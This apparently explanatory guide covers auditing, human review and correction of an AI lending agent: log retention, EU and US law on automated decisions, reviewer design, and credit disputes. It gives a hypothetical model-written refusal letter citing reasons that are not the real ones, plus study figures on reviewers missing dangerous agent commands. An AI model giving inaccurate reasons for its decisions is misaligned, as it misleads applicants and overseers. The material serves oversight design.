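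The example applicant's letter went out on 7 October 2026, so the lender must keep these records until at least 7 November 2028. Regulation B does not specifically mention agent logs. But the agent gave the employee two ratios and a note before she decided, and these probably count as information used to evaluate the application. The lender should therefore keep them for the full period. It can delete data that did not affect the decision, such as the duration of each model call, much sooner.

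The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems from December 2027, divided between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article does not require a blockchain or any other cryptographic protection.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change either period. A lender that builds its own agent may be both provider and deployer. A lender that buys one should make sure the contract lets it obtain any logs the supplier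 controls.

Under both articles, financial institutions that must follow internal governance rules under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. Neither article sets a separate retention period for these institutions, so a bank has to check the financial rules that apply to it. A lender outside those rules must keep the logs for the ordinary minimum of six months.

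Keeping logs for six months would cover the example applicant, who complains after three, but not someone who discovers a year later that a lender used the wrong credit file. One purpose of a lending log is to let people challenge decisions, so a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" may need to be longer than six months.

### Keeping less credit data in the log

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a task requires. A complete audit trail conflicts with this principle because it contains the same credit reports and bank statements that the lender is trying to protect. At 10,000 applications a month, 25 months of records would cover about 250,000 applications. A thief who copied an unprotected log would get the credit reports in it without having to attack the bureau.

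Deleting all the content would go too far, because the lender could no longer explain a refusal. datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection publication, describes the AI Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. The lender can build on that idea by setting a period for each kind of data instead of one period for everything:

| Data | Where to keep it | How long |
|---|---|---|
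| Times, identifiers, policy results and fingerprints | Append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes | 25 months |
| Credit report, application documents, agent's draft and final letter | Encrypted store, separate from the log | 25 months |
| Full text the model received in each round | References to the stored documents, plus any new text | 25 months |
| Response times and other performance data | Ordinary monitoring system | 30 days |

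These periods suit the American lender when there is no investigation or dispute. The 30 days are an invented choice.

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems handling sensitive data store that data separately and put references to it in the monitoring records. Developers can then investigate a slow server without seeing applicants' finances. References also prevent duplication. An agent's context usually includes the results of earlier calls, so a log of every round in a six-round run could contain the same credit report six times. With references, the lender can store the report once and record which version the model received in each round.

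Encryption lets the lender show an auditor only the relevant records. In Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, so the lender can give an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand only those three keys. But the system derives these keys from a batch key, and anyone who obtains the batch key can read every event in the batch. If a court orders the lender to hand over the batch key, the lender can no longer limit which events in that batch are disclosed.

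Batch keys also make deletion difficult. Deleting the key for one event is not enough, because the software can derive it again from the batch key. Destroying the batch key would make other applicants' records unreadable too. The lender could instead generate a separate random key for each application and destroy it after 25 months. It must also destroy any backup copies of the key. The hash chain would remain valid because it covers fingerprints of the encrypted content, not the readable content.

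A fingerprint can reveal private data if the data has only a few possible values. A credit score between 300 and 850 has 551 possible values, so someone who found a score's fingerprint could hash all of them and look for a match. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it and storing that number with the encrypted content. After the lender destroys the key, the log would still contain the application number and the time of each event. Whether the lender can keep these depends on how easily someone could link them to the applicant, so it should also delete the list that connects application numbers to names once it has no other reason to keep it.

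## Placing human review where it can change the outcome

The audit record for the example applicant shows that employee 17 released the refusal without opening the repayment letter, the one document that could have changed the decision. A lender with 10,000 applications a month can't examine every step closely, so it has to work out where an employee's time will prevent the most harm.

### Four kinds of review

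An employee can approve a single tool call before the software carries it out, review a drafted decision before the applicant receives it, check a sample of past cases, or stop the whole system.

Having an employee approve individual calls is useful only when the employee has information that the code doesn't. The credit-report server already checks each soft inquiry against the lender's records, so an employee asked to approve it would only look up the same facts, up to 480 times a day. Approval can be useful for a second inquiry after a timeout, because someone may have to phone the bureau first.

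| Event | Suitable review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soft inquiry | A sample afterwards | Code has checked the facts, and there are too many calls to approve one by one |
| Hard inquiry | Code checks the consent; an employee approves only unusual requests, such as a second inquiry | The inquiry can lower the applicant's score, and the lender can't undo it |
| Refusal | An employee reviews the draft | The lender can still correct the decision |
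| Sent letter | A sample afterwards, and power to stop further letters | Nobody can recall the letter, but the lender can find the cause and reopen the case |

The power to stop the agent matters most when one fault affects many applicants. Suppose a developer updates the wrapper and it starts dropping the field that marks loans as repaid. If the lender refuses 1,000 people a month, it sends about 48 refusals each working day, and a stop at midday holds back half of that day's letters. The stop switch should revoke the agent's token and hold outgoing letters, so that it works whatever the model does next. Any reviewer should be able to use it without asking permission, because a mistaken stop delays letters by only a few hours. Only a manager who knows what caused the problem should be able to restart the agent.

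### What European law counts as human involvement

US federal credit law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, but it gives applicants no general right to have a person review the refusal. European law does give them that right, so a lender that also serves people in Europe needs to know which kinds of review satisfy it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least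 let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Employee 17's click might not be enough to take the refusal outside Article 22. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human review to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. If she released every draft without looking at the evidence, a regulator could reasonably treat the refusals as fully automated.

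A decision can also happen before the lender does anything. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

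The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the applicant's protection. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the lender could not, because it didn't have that information. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the Article 22 duty therefore falls on the bureau as well as the lender. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

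The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another. The CJEU did not decide whether the same reasoning applies to a lender whose employees almost always follow its agent's drafts, but a court might extend it to that case. The lender should therefore not assume that having a person at the end makes the earlier steps irrelevant.

The EU is now revising Article 22. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the European Commission's original proposal as a move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. The member states' compromise, however, set out in April in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions.

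A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), clarifies that a lender could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. That would make automatic refusals easier to defend, though the applicant could still ask for human intervention. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until a new law replaces it.

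Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives a consumer the right to human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. She can ask for an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A review before the decision letter goes out doesn't remove her right to another review afterwards, and the lender should assign the later one to someone other than the first reviewer. The directive applies from 20 November 2026 through national laws, so the details can vary between countries.

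The United Kingdom loosened its rules on automated decisions when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from 5 February 2026. Lenders may now generally make significant decisions automatically unless they use sensitive data, such as data about health. They must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so its classification again depends on what the reviewer actually did.

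From 2 December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require a person to approve every credit decision.

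### Evidence that reviewers miss errors

People with the legal authority to override a system may not notice when they should. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature that lets a model approve the agent's actions in place of the user. The post gives no sample size, period or method for the figure.

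The figure does not show that users approved anything harmful. If 95% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of them. A better measure is the share of dangerous requests that people stop, which the approval rate doesn't measure. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present manual approval as ineffective, because it was introducing an alternative.

A later Anthropic experiment, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), addresses the first problem. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.

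Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with repeated approval becoming a habit. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the commands at random points in the session, so the testers who had seen many prompts may have differed in other ways. The testers were also reviewing code and had none of their own work at stake, so a lender's employees may catch more or less than 13.6% of wrong refusals. The result is still a good reason for the lender to measure how many they catch.

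*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring choices with advice from an AI system. Participants whose system discriminated by gender were as likely to follow its advice as those whose system was designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the system.

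In this experiment, reviewers who received discriminatory advice were free to disagree with it but did so no more often than those who received fair advice. This shows that professional experience is not enough to make people reject bad advice. The experiment measured discrimination, so it can't show how often a loan officer would overlook a repaid car loan.

### Designs that help

Reviewers seem to do better when they have to think about the case before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who answered questions about nutrition. Participants who had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation. Participants rated the most helpful designs lowest, so a lender should not choose a review screen just because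 its employees like it.

It may also help to have people review something larger than a single action. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its coding agent proposed, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject more of them because they want the work done differently. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people pay more attention to plans, though it fits the lender's choice to review whole refusals instead of every inquiry.

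Code or a second model can catch some errors before a person reviews them. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. On a separate set of 52 dangerous actions from real work, an earlier version missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work was not consent to overwrite its history. The lender avoids this judgement for hard inquiries by having its code check the recorded consent.

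The same check excludes the agent's own messages, because a persuasive explanation might lead to a bad decision. The check performed worse when Anthropic added those messages and the tool results. That test involved a model rather than people, but a fluent explanation can also convince an employee, so she should see the evidence before the agent's account of it.

Parkinson and colleagues propose reducing the number of approvals by having the system's owner set limits in advance. Within those limits, the agent could get extra access for a limited time, and each grant would count against a budget. They have not yet tested the idea, but the lender's permission policy already includes the simpler part of it, fixed limits.

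### Reviewing 10,000 drafts or 1,500

The lender could have employees look briefly at every draft or spend longer on the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 monthly drafts are wrong. If an employee spends two minutes on each draft and catches 30% of the errors:

10,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 333 hours

200 × (1 − 0.30) = 140 errors left

Now suppose that employees see only 1,500 drafts, which contain 70% of the errors, or 140. They spend an average of 12 minutes on each and catch 80% of the errors in front of them:

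1,500 × 12 minutes = 300 hours

140 × 0.80 = 112 errors caught

200 − 112 = 88 errors left

The second plan takes 33 fewer hours and leaves 52 fewer errors. The 1,500 drafts could consist of 1,000 refusals at eight minutes each and 500 cases that failed a data check at 20 minutes each, so a person would still review every refusal. If the lender refused 3,000 people a month, the work would rise to 567 hours and the lender would need more staff.

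All of these rates are assumptions, and the second plan depends heavily on how many errors the referral rules find:

| Share of the errors in the referred drafts | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 112 | 88 |
| 50% | 80 | 120 |
| 37.5% | 60 | 140 |
| 30% | 48 | 152 |
| 15% | 24 | 176 |

At 37.5%, the two plans leave the same number of errors. Below that, a quick look at every draft leaves fewer errors, though it takes slightly longer. The last row shows the result if the lender picked 1,500 drafts at random, which would contain about 15% of the errors. The referral rules therefore have to be at least two and a half times as good as chance to match a quick look at every draft.

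Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct drafts. If they did this to 1% of correct drafts, the quick review of everything would add 98 new errors to the 140 it missed, for a total of 238, which is more than the 200 the lender started with. The longer review would add about 14 new errors, for a total of 102.

Under the second plan, nobody looks at the other 8,500 drafts, which contain 60 errors if the referral rules work as assumed. Most of these would be mistaken approvals, because every refusal goes to a reviewer. The lender can use the 33 hours it saves to check 165 of these drafts at random each month. They would contain only about one error on average, so a month without errors would prove little. Over a year, the lender would check 1,980 drafts containing about 14 errors. If the rules referred only 30% of the errors, the same sample would contain about 33, enough for the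 lender to tell that the rules were missing too much.

### The reviewer's screen, authority and workload

The screen should ask a question that the reviewer can answer from evidence. For the example applicant, it could look like this:

```
Application A-1042
Why you have this case: a document contradicts the report

Question: does the applicant still owe the car loan?

Credit report, 5 October: car loan, open, $390 a month
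Repayment letter: open the document to continue

Your finding: repaid / still owed / proof needed
```

Until the reviewer answers, the screen doesn't show the agent's recommendation or either ratio, and no answer is preselected. Code then recalculates the ratio, and the screen shows the draft letter. If she marked the loan as repaid, the ratio is 35% and the system can't release a refusal based on the 40% rule. With this screen, Employee 17 would have had to open the document before releasing the original letter. She could still have opened it without reading it, so the screen also asks for a finding.

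For a refusal with no failed check, the reviewer can do a simpler review, comparing the largest payments with the report and confirming the income against a payslip. The screen should link each figure to its source so she doesn't spend her eight minutes searching for documents.

The reviewer needs the authority to act on what she finds. She should be able to correct an input, hold the letter, ask the applicant for proof and authorise a second soft inquiry. If she needs a manager's approval to disagree with a draft but not to accept it, accepting will be easier. The lender should not pay or rank reviewers by how many drafts they clear.

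The 300 hours come to about 14 hours per working day. Three people could each review about 24 drafts a day in a little under five hours, leaving time for phone calls and other work. Anthropic's finding about long sessions supports regular breaks, but it doesn't show how many loan files are too many, because a file takes far longer to read than a command. If the queue grows, the lender should hold the letters or bring in more reviewers. Cutting review time to two minutes per draft would keep the queue moving, but at the assumed rates it would reduce the share of errors caught from 80% to 30%.

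### Measures that reveal routine approval

The most direct test is to put drafts with known errors into the queue, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The lender can build them from invented applicants and make sure they don't trigger a real inquiry or letter. If it adds 30 a month and reviewers catch 24, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. After three months, the margin falls to about eight points. The lender should tell reviewers that the queue contains tests, but not which drafts are tests. With three reviewers, each would get only ten test drafts a month, too few to judge individual performance fairly.

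The share of drafts that reviewers release unchanged is much less informative. In the worked example, reviewers catch 80% of the errors by correcting 112 of 1,500 drafts, and they still release 92.5% of the drafts unchanged. Critics of permission prompts cite almost exactly that approval rate as a sign of inattention. A sudden rise could still be worth investigating, since either the drafts have improved or the reviewers have stopped checking them.

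The audit trail already contains some warning signs of careless review. It shows how long each document was open and whether the reviewer released a draft in seconds when most drafts take minutes. The lender can also compare these figures between the first and last hours of a shift. A supervisor should use them to choose which cases to reread, not as proof of carelessness, because some files are simple and a fast decision may be right.

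A second reviewer can judge a small share of the drafts without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the question on the screen is unclear or the guidance on exceptions is too vague. Agreement is less conclusive, because both people may have trusted the same wrong entry in the credit report. The lender should therefore track how often a complaint leads it to reverse a refusal, and check whether the reviewer in those cases had the evidence on her screen at the time.

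## Explaining and correcting a decision

The lender sent the example applicant a refusal letter on 7 October 2026 because it had counted a car loan she no longer owed. She is most likely to spot that mistake, but only if the letter points her to the loan.

### What the letter must tell her

Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must include the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. It isn't enough to write that she failed to meet internal standards or that her score was too low. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help.

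The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties because the lender relied on a credit report. The letter must name the bureau, give its contact details and explain that the bureau did not make the decision. It must also tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her report and that she can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. A lender that used a credit score would have to disclose the score too, but this lender's 40% rule doesn't use one.

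The applicant complains in January, after the 60 days have passed. She can still get the free copy that federal law allows everyone each year, and she can still dispute an entry.

### A fluent letter with the wrong reasons

Suppose the lender had let the model write the whole letter. It might have produced this:

> We cannot currently offer you a loan. Your credit history is relatively short, and several recent inquiries suggest you are seeking new credit. We encourage you to build a longer record of on-time payments and apply again.

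Both facts could be true of her, and a reviewer might find the letter reasonable. But the 40% rule doesn't use the length of her credit history or the number of inquiries. An applicant who believed this letter would wait a year and apply again, and the repaid car loan might still be in her file.

The lender can test a stated reason by changing the fact behind it and running the rule again. Without her car loan, the applicant's ratio would fall from 42.8% to 35% and she would pass. If her credit history were ten years longer, the ratio would stay the same and she would still fail. When an applicant fails two rules, fixing only one doesn't change the decision, so the code should list every rule she failed.

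### Reasons taken from the recorded rule

The lender can avoid the problem by building the reasons from the audit record:

```
rule failed:   debt-to-income ratio above 40%
ratio used:    42.8%
payments used: $2,140 (credit report, 5 October 2026)
income used:   $5,000 (application)
largest debts: car loan, $390, open
```

Each rule has one approved sentence, and code fills in the figures:

> We declined your application because your monthly debt payments are too high for your income. We counted payments of $2,140 a month, which is 42.8% of your monthly income of $5,000. Our limit is 40%. The payments include a car loan of $390 a month that your credit report lists as open.

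The model can still write the greeting and the next steps, but code adds this paragraph afterwards. If an employee edits the paragraph, code should compare the new version with the record before the letter goes out.

Regulation B's sample form includes a shorter reason, "excessive obligations in relation to income". That would describe the rule correctly but wouldn't direct the applicant to the car loan. The lender can include the extra figures at no extra expense, and they give the applicant something to check.

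If the lender used a points-based score, it would need a way to rank the reasons for its decision. One method the official commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. Suppose she gets 50 points for payment history against an average of 55, and 20 for existing debts against an average of 45. She is 25 points below average on debts and only 5 below on payment history, so the lender would list her debts first. If a language model judged the whole file instead, there would be no points to compare, and its explanation could be as unreliable as the invented letter.

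### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendments

The CFPB once had guidance on this problem. Under Circular 2022-03, lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons for their decisions. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the sample forms if the listed reasons didn't accurately identify the real ones. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the second circular created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it.

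The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general reasons for the whole list. The agency wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and did not claim that every document on the list had misread the law.

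The lender's duty hardly changes, because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which still requires specific reasons. The risk of federal enforcement has probably fallen, since the CFPB also promised not to prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. But applicants can still sue, and state attorneys general and other federal agencies have overlapping powers, according to the notice.

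The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes:

| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The regulation no longer recognises claims against a neutral policy that harms a protected group disproportionately |
| Discouragement | The ban on discouraging applicants now covers words and images directed at them, but not general practices such as where a lender opens branches |
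| Special-purpose credit programmes | For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible |

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, confirms that the rule does not change the provisions on adverse action notices and record retention. Applicants are therefore still entitled to specific reasons, and lenders must still keep records for 25 months.

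The first change does affect the lender's other checks. If its system refused one ethnic group more often, an applicant suing under Regulation B would now have to show intent, for example that the lender had chosen a neutral-looking factor as a proxy for race. State law may still allow a claim without proof of intent, including for personal loans, and a federal lawsuit to overturn the rule was still pending in August. So a lender that stopped testing its system for unequal results would take a considerable legal risk.

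### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law treats the explanation as a matter of data protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached that result.

The CJEU ruled that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The Court suggested that the company could instead explain how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The lender's test on the car loan already does this.

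The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information, which SCHUFA had given for withholding its weights. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law may not automatically exclude the person's right when a trade secret is involved.

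Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system, which in the worked case is the lender. A person seriously affected by a decision can request "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender could answer that a model read the applicant's payslip and repayment letter, code calculated the ratio and applied the rule, and an employee released the refusal. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it may add little for consumer loans. It also depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 probably delays it in practice.

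### Disputing the car loan

The American applicant can learn from an explanation which entry is wrong, but the lender can't correct it at the source. She can dispute it with the finance company, which supplied the entry, or with the bureau. Sichelman, in *How to Resolve Issues in a Homebuyer’s Credit Report*, recommends starting with the supplier and sending copies of any evidence by certified mail. If the finance company finds that the entry was wrong, it must tell all three national bureaus, which helps because it may have sent the same entry to each of them.

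| Who acts | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance company, if she writes to it directly | Investigate, then correct the entry or confirm it | Generally 30 days |
| Bureau | Forward her dispute and all relevant information to the finance company | 5 business days |
| Bureau | Complete a reasonable investigation, free of charge | 30 days, or 45 if she sends further relevant information during that time |
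| Bureau | Send her the result and a revised report | 5 business days after it finishes |
| Lender | Reconsider its refusal | None under the dispute rules |

If the bureau receives her dispute on 11 January 2027, it has until 10 February, or until 25 February with the extension. If the bureau deletes an entry, it may restore it only after the company that supplied the entry certifies that the entry is complete and accurate. The bureau must tell her within five business days of restoring it.

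She could also complain to the CFPB, but Mondaq's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul Of Consumer Complaint System* reports that the agency now wants people to go to the credit bureau first. The CFPB received more than 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. The agency attributes part of the rise to credit repair companies and to AI tools that file complaints on people's behalf.

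It is hard to tell whether complaining helps. According to the CFPB, the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with a correction or other non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Sichelman cites a ProPublica investigation that found TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before and Experian hardly at all. The number of successful complaints can rise while the success rate falls, because there are so many more complaints. The CFPB also admits that companies used the relief category inconsistently.

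### How Equifax handled disputes

A dispute helps only if someone reads it. The CFPB's January 2025 order *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, which also covered the company's coding errors, describes an almost entirely automated dispute process. Equifax usually reduced a dispute to one or two numeric codes, a little text and any attached documents. The creditor replied with a two-digit code, and in the vast majority of cases Equifax followed the code without reviewing it, even when the consumer's documents contradicted the creditor.

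The applicant's repayment letter might not have helped her. Equifax generally required documents to show the full account number and rejected many otherwise reliable ones that showed only part of it. It did not tell people why it had rejected a document, and its employees never looked at most documents submitted online. If someone disputed the same entry more than twice within 90 days without new information, Equifax presumed the dispute was frivolous.

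Some letters about the results of investigations said both that Equifax had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. Between February 2022 and May 2023, about 250,000 people received letters saying that an investigation was still in progress when it had already ended.

The order imposed a $15 million penalty and required Equifax to:

- look for replies from creditors that make no sense or conflict with its own data
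- check earlier disputes about an item before rejecting a new one as frivolous
- show the entry before and after the investigation in its letters
- keep a single record of each dispute for three years

These requirements could help people like the applicant, but Equifax had a year to test its new forms and letters on consumers, then another 120 days to introduce the online dispute system.

The order is due to last at least five years after that testing, but the agency can end it sooner. In November 2025, the CFPB (2025) ended a 2023 order against TransUnion early and waived any alleged breaches of it. In June 2026, the CFPB's case page, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, showed no early termination of the Equifax order. ProPublica found no comparable fall in relief at Equifax, and Sichelman thinks the Equifax order is the likely reason. That is plausible, but three companies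 are too few to rule out other explanations.

### Copies that the correction does not reach

Suppose the bureau marks the car loan as repaid on 3 February. The lender's systems still contain the old entry in several places:

| Copy | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| Credit report in the audit store | Keep it unchanged, because it shows why the lender refused her, but mark it as superseded |
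| Ratio of 42.8% in the application file | Recalculate it from the corrected report |
| Notes in the agent's memory | Delete every note based on the old report |
| Past cases used to test the system | Correct the expected answer |
| The refusal | Have an employee reopen the application |

The agent's memory is the easiest place to overlook when correcting a decision. Some harnesses save a model's notes for later runs. If one note reads "applicant has an open car loan, ratio 42.8%", the agent may repeat it even when it has the corrected report. The harness should store the report's version with each note, so that code can find and delete every note derived from a superseded report.

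The lender may never hear of the correction. A bureau that deletes a disputed item must, if the applicant asks, notify lenders that received her report in the previous six months. But changing a loan from open to repaid may not count as a deletion, so she should send the corrected report to the lender herself. An employee can then reopen the application and authorise a second soft inquiry, and this time she passes the 40% rule.

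An applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by the time her credit file is corrected. On a three-year loan of $10,000, an interest rate of 18% instead of 12% costs about $1,058 more in total, and correcting the file will not return that money.

The people affected by Equifax's duplicated debts had a similar problem. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $2.2 million settlement over duplicate collection accounts* reports that the company notified 37,651 people in August and September 2022, but they could not claim money from the settlement until 2026. Each valid claim can pay up to $600. If everyone had claimed, the fund would have paid about $58 per person before legal costs.

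### Three days of incomplete reports

A fault in the lender's own software can require the same repairs for many people at once. The numbers in this example are assumed.

The lender runs three copies of its credit-report server. On Monday morning a developer installs a new wrapper on two of them, and over three working days those two handle about 1,000 of the 1,440 applications. The bureau sends long reports in pages, but the new wrapper keeps only the first page. The missing pages can contain further debts or recent corrections, such as an update showing that the borrower has just repaid a loan. The wrapper also replaces the report's stated number of accounts with the number on the first page, so the shortened report passes the completeness check.

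On Wednesday afternoon an employee sees student loan payments on a bank statement but no student loan in the credit report. She uses the stop switch. The credit-report server now rejects every call, whether from the agent or the fixed workflow, and the letter system holds its queued letters. The lender also needs to pause payouts, because some of the approvals may be wrong.

The authorization server then revokes all current tokens for the credit-report server, including exchanged ones, so a run that started before the stop cannot resume with an old permission. The lender can keep its API key for the bureau because nobody has stolen it. If the log contained requests the lender could not explain, the lender should also have the bureau replace the key.

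After saving a copy of the log, a developer looks for the affected cases:

```
handled    = applications where wrapper version = 12
incomplete = handled where pages stored < pages stated by the bureau
```

The first line finds about 1,000 applications and the second finds 120. This search works only because the lender kept the bureau's original response, which includes the number of pages. From the wrapper's version alone, the report would look complete.

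The lender first asks the bureau for the missing pages of the same 120 reports, which need not create a new inquiry. Suppose the bureau still has them for 110. For the other ten, whether the lender may make a new soft inquiry depends on the application:

| State of the application | Permissible purpose for a new report |
|---|---|
| Open, or approved but not yet paid out | The applicant's pending request for credit |
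| Paid out | Review of the borrower's account |
| Refused | None, unless the applicant asks to reopen the application or gives written permission |

None of these checks requires a hard inquiry, and an unnecessary one can be difficult to remove. *Do you qualify for a payment from the $30 million Equifax class* (Gendron, 2026) describes a settlement for people who had disputed hard inquiries on their Equifax reports.

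The code then recalculates each ratio with the income and the rule that applied on the original day. If the lender used a newer rule, it could not tell whether a changed result came from the missing pages. Once all 120 reports are complete, 18 decisions change, which is 15% of the incomplete reports and 1.8% of the applications that the faulty wrapper handled. An employee reviews all 18, and each group needs a different message:

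- **Seven people wrongly refused.** The lender tells them that it made the mistake, reopens their applications on the original terms and asks whether they have borrowed elsewhere at a higher cost.
- **Six people wrongly approved but not yet paid.** Withdrawing an approval is a new unfavourable decision and needs its own notice with the real reason. If an applicant has already accepted a binding offer, the lender may have to honour it.
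- **Five people wrongly approved and paid.** Their loans stand. The lender can tell them that it overlooked some of their debts and offer help if they struggle with the payments, but it should not demand early repayment for its own error.

The other 102 decisions stay the same, but some were refusals. If a refusal letter quoted a ratio of 44% and the complete report gives 47%, the lender should send a corrected letter, because the applicant may use those figures to decide which debts to repay.

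Before a manager restarts the system, the harness deletes any agent notes based on the 120 incomplete reports. The developers also replace the daily test file, which passed on all three days of the fault because it listed eight accounts on a single page. The new file has 13 accounts on two pages, with a correction on the second page.
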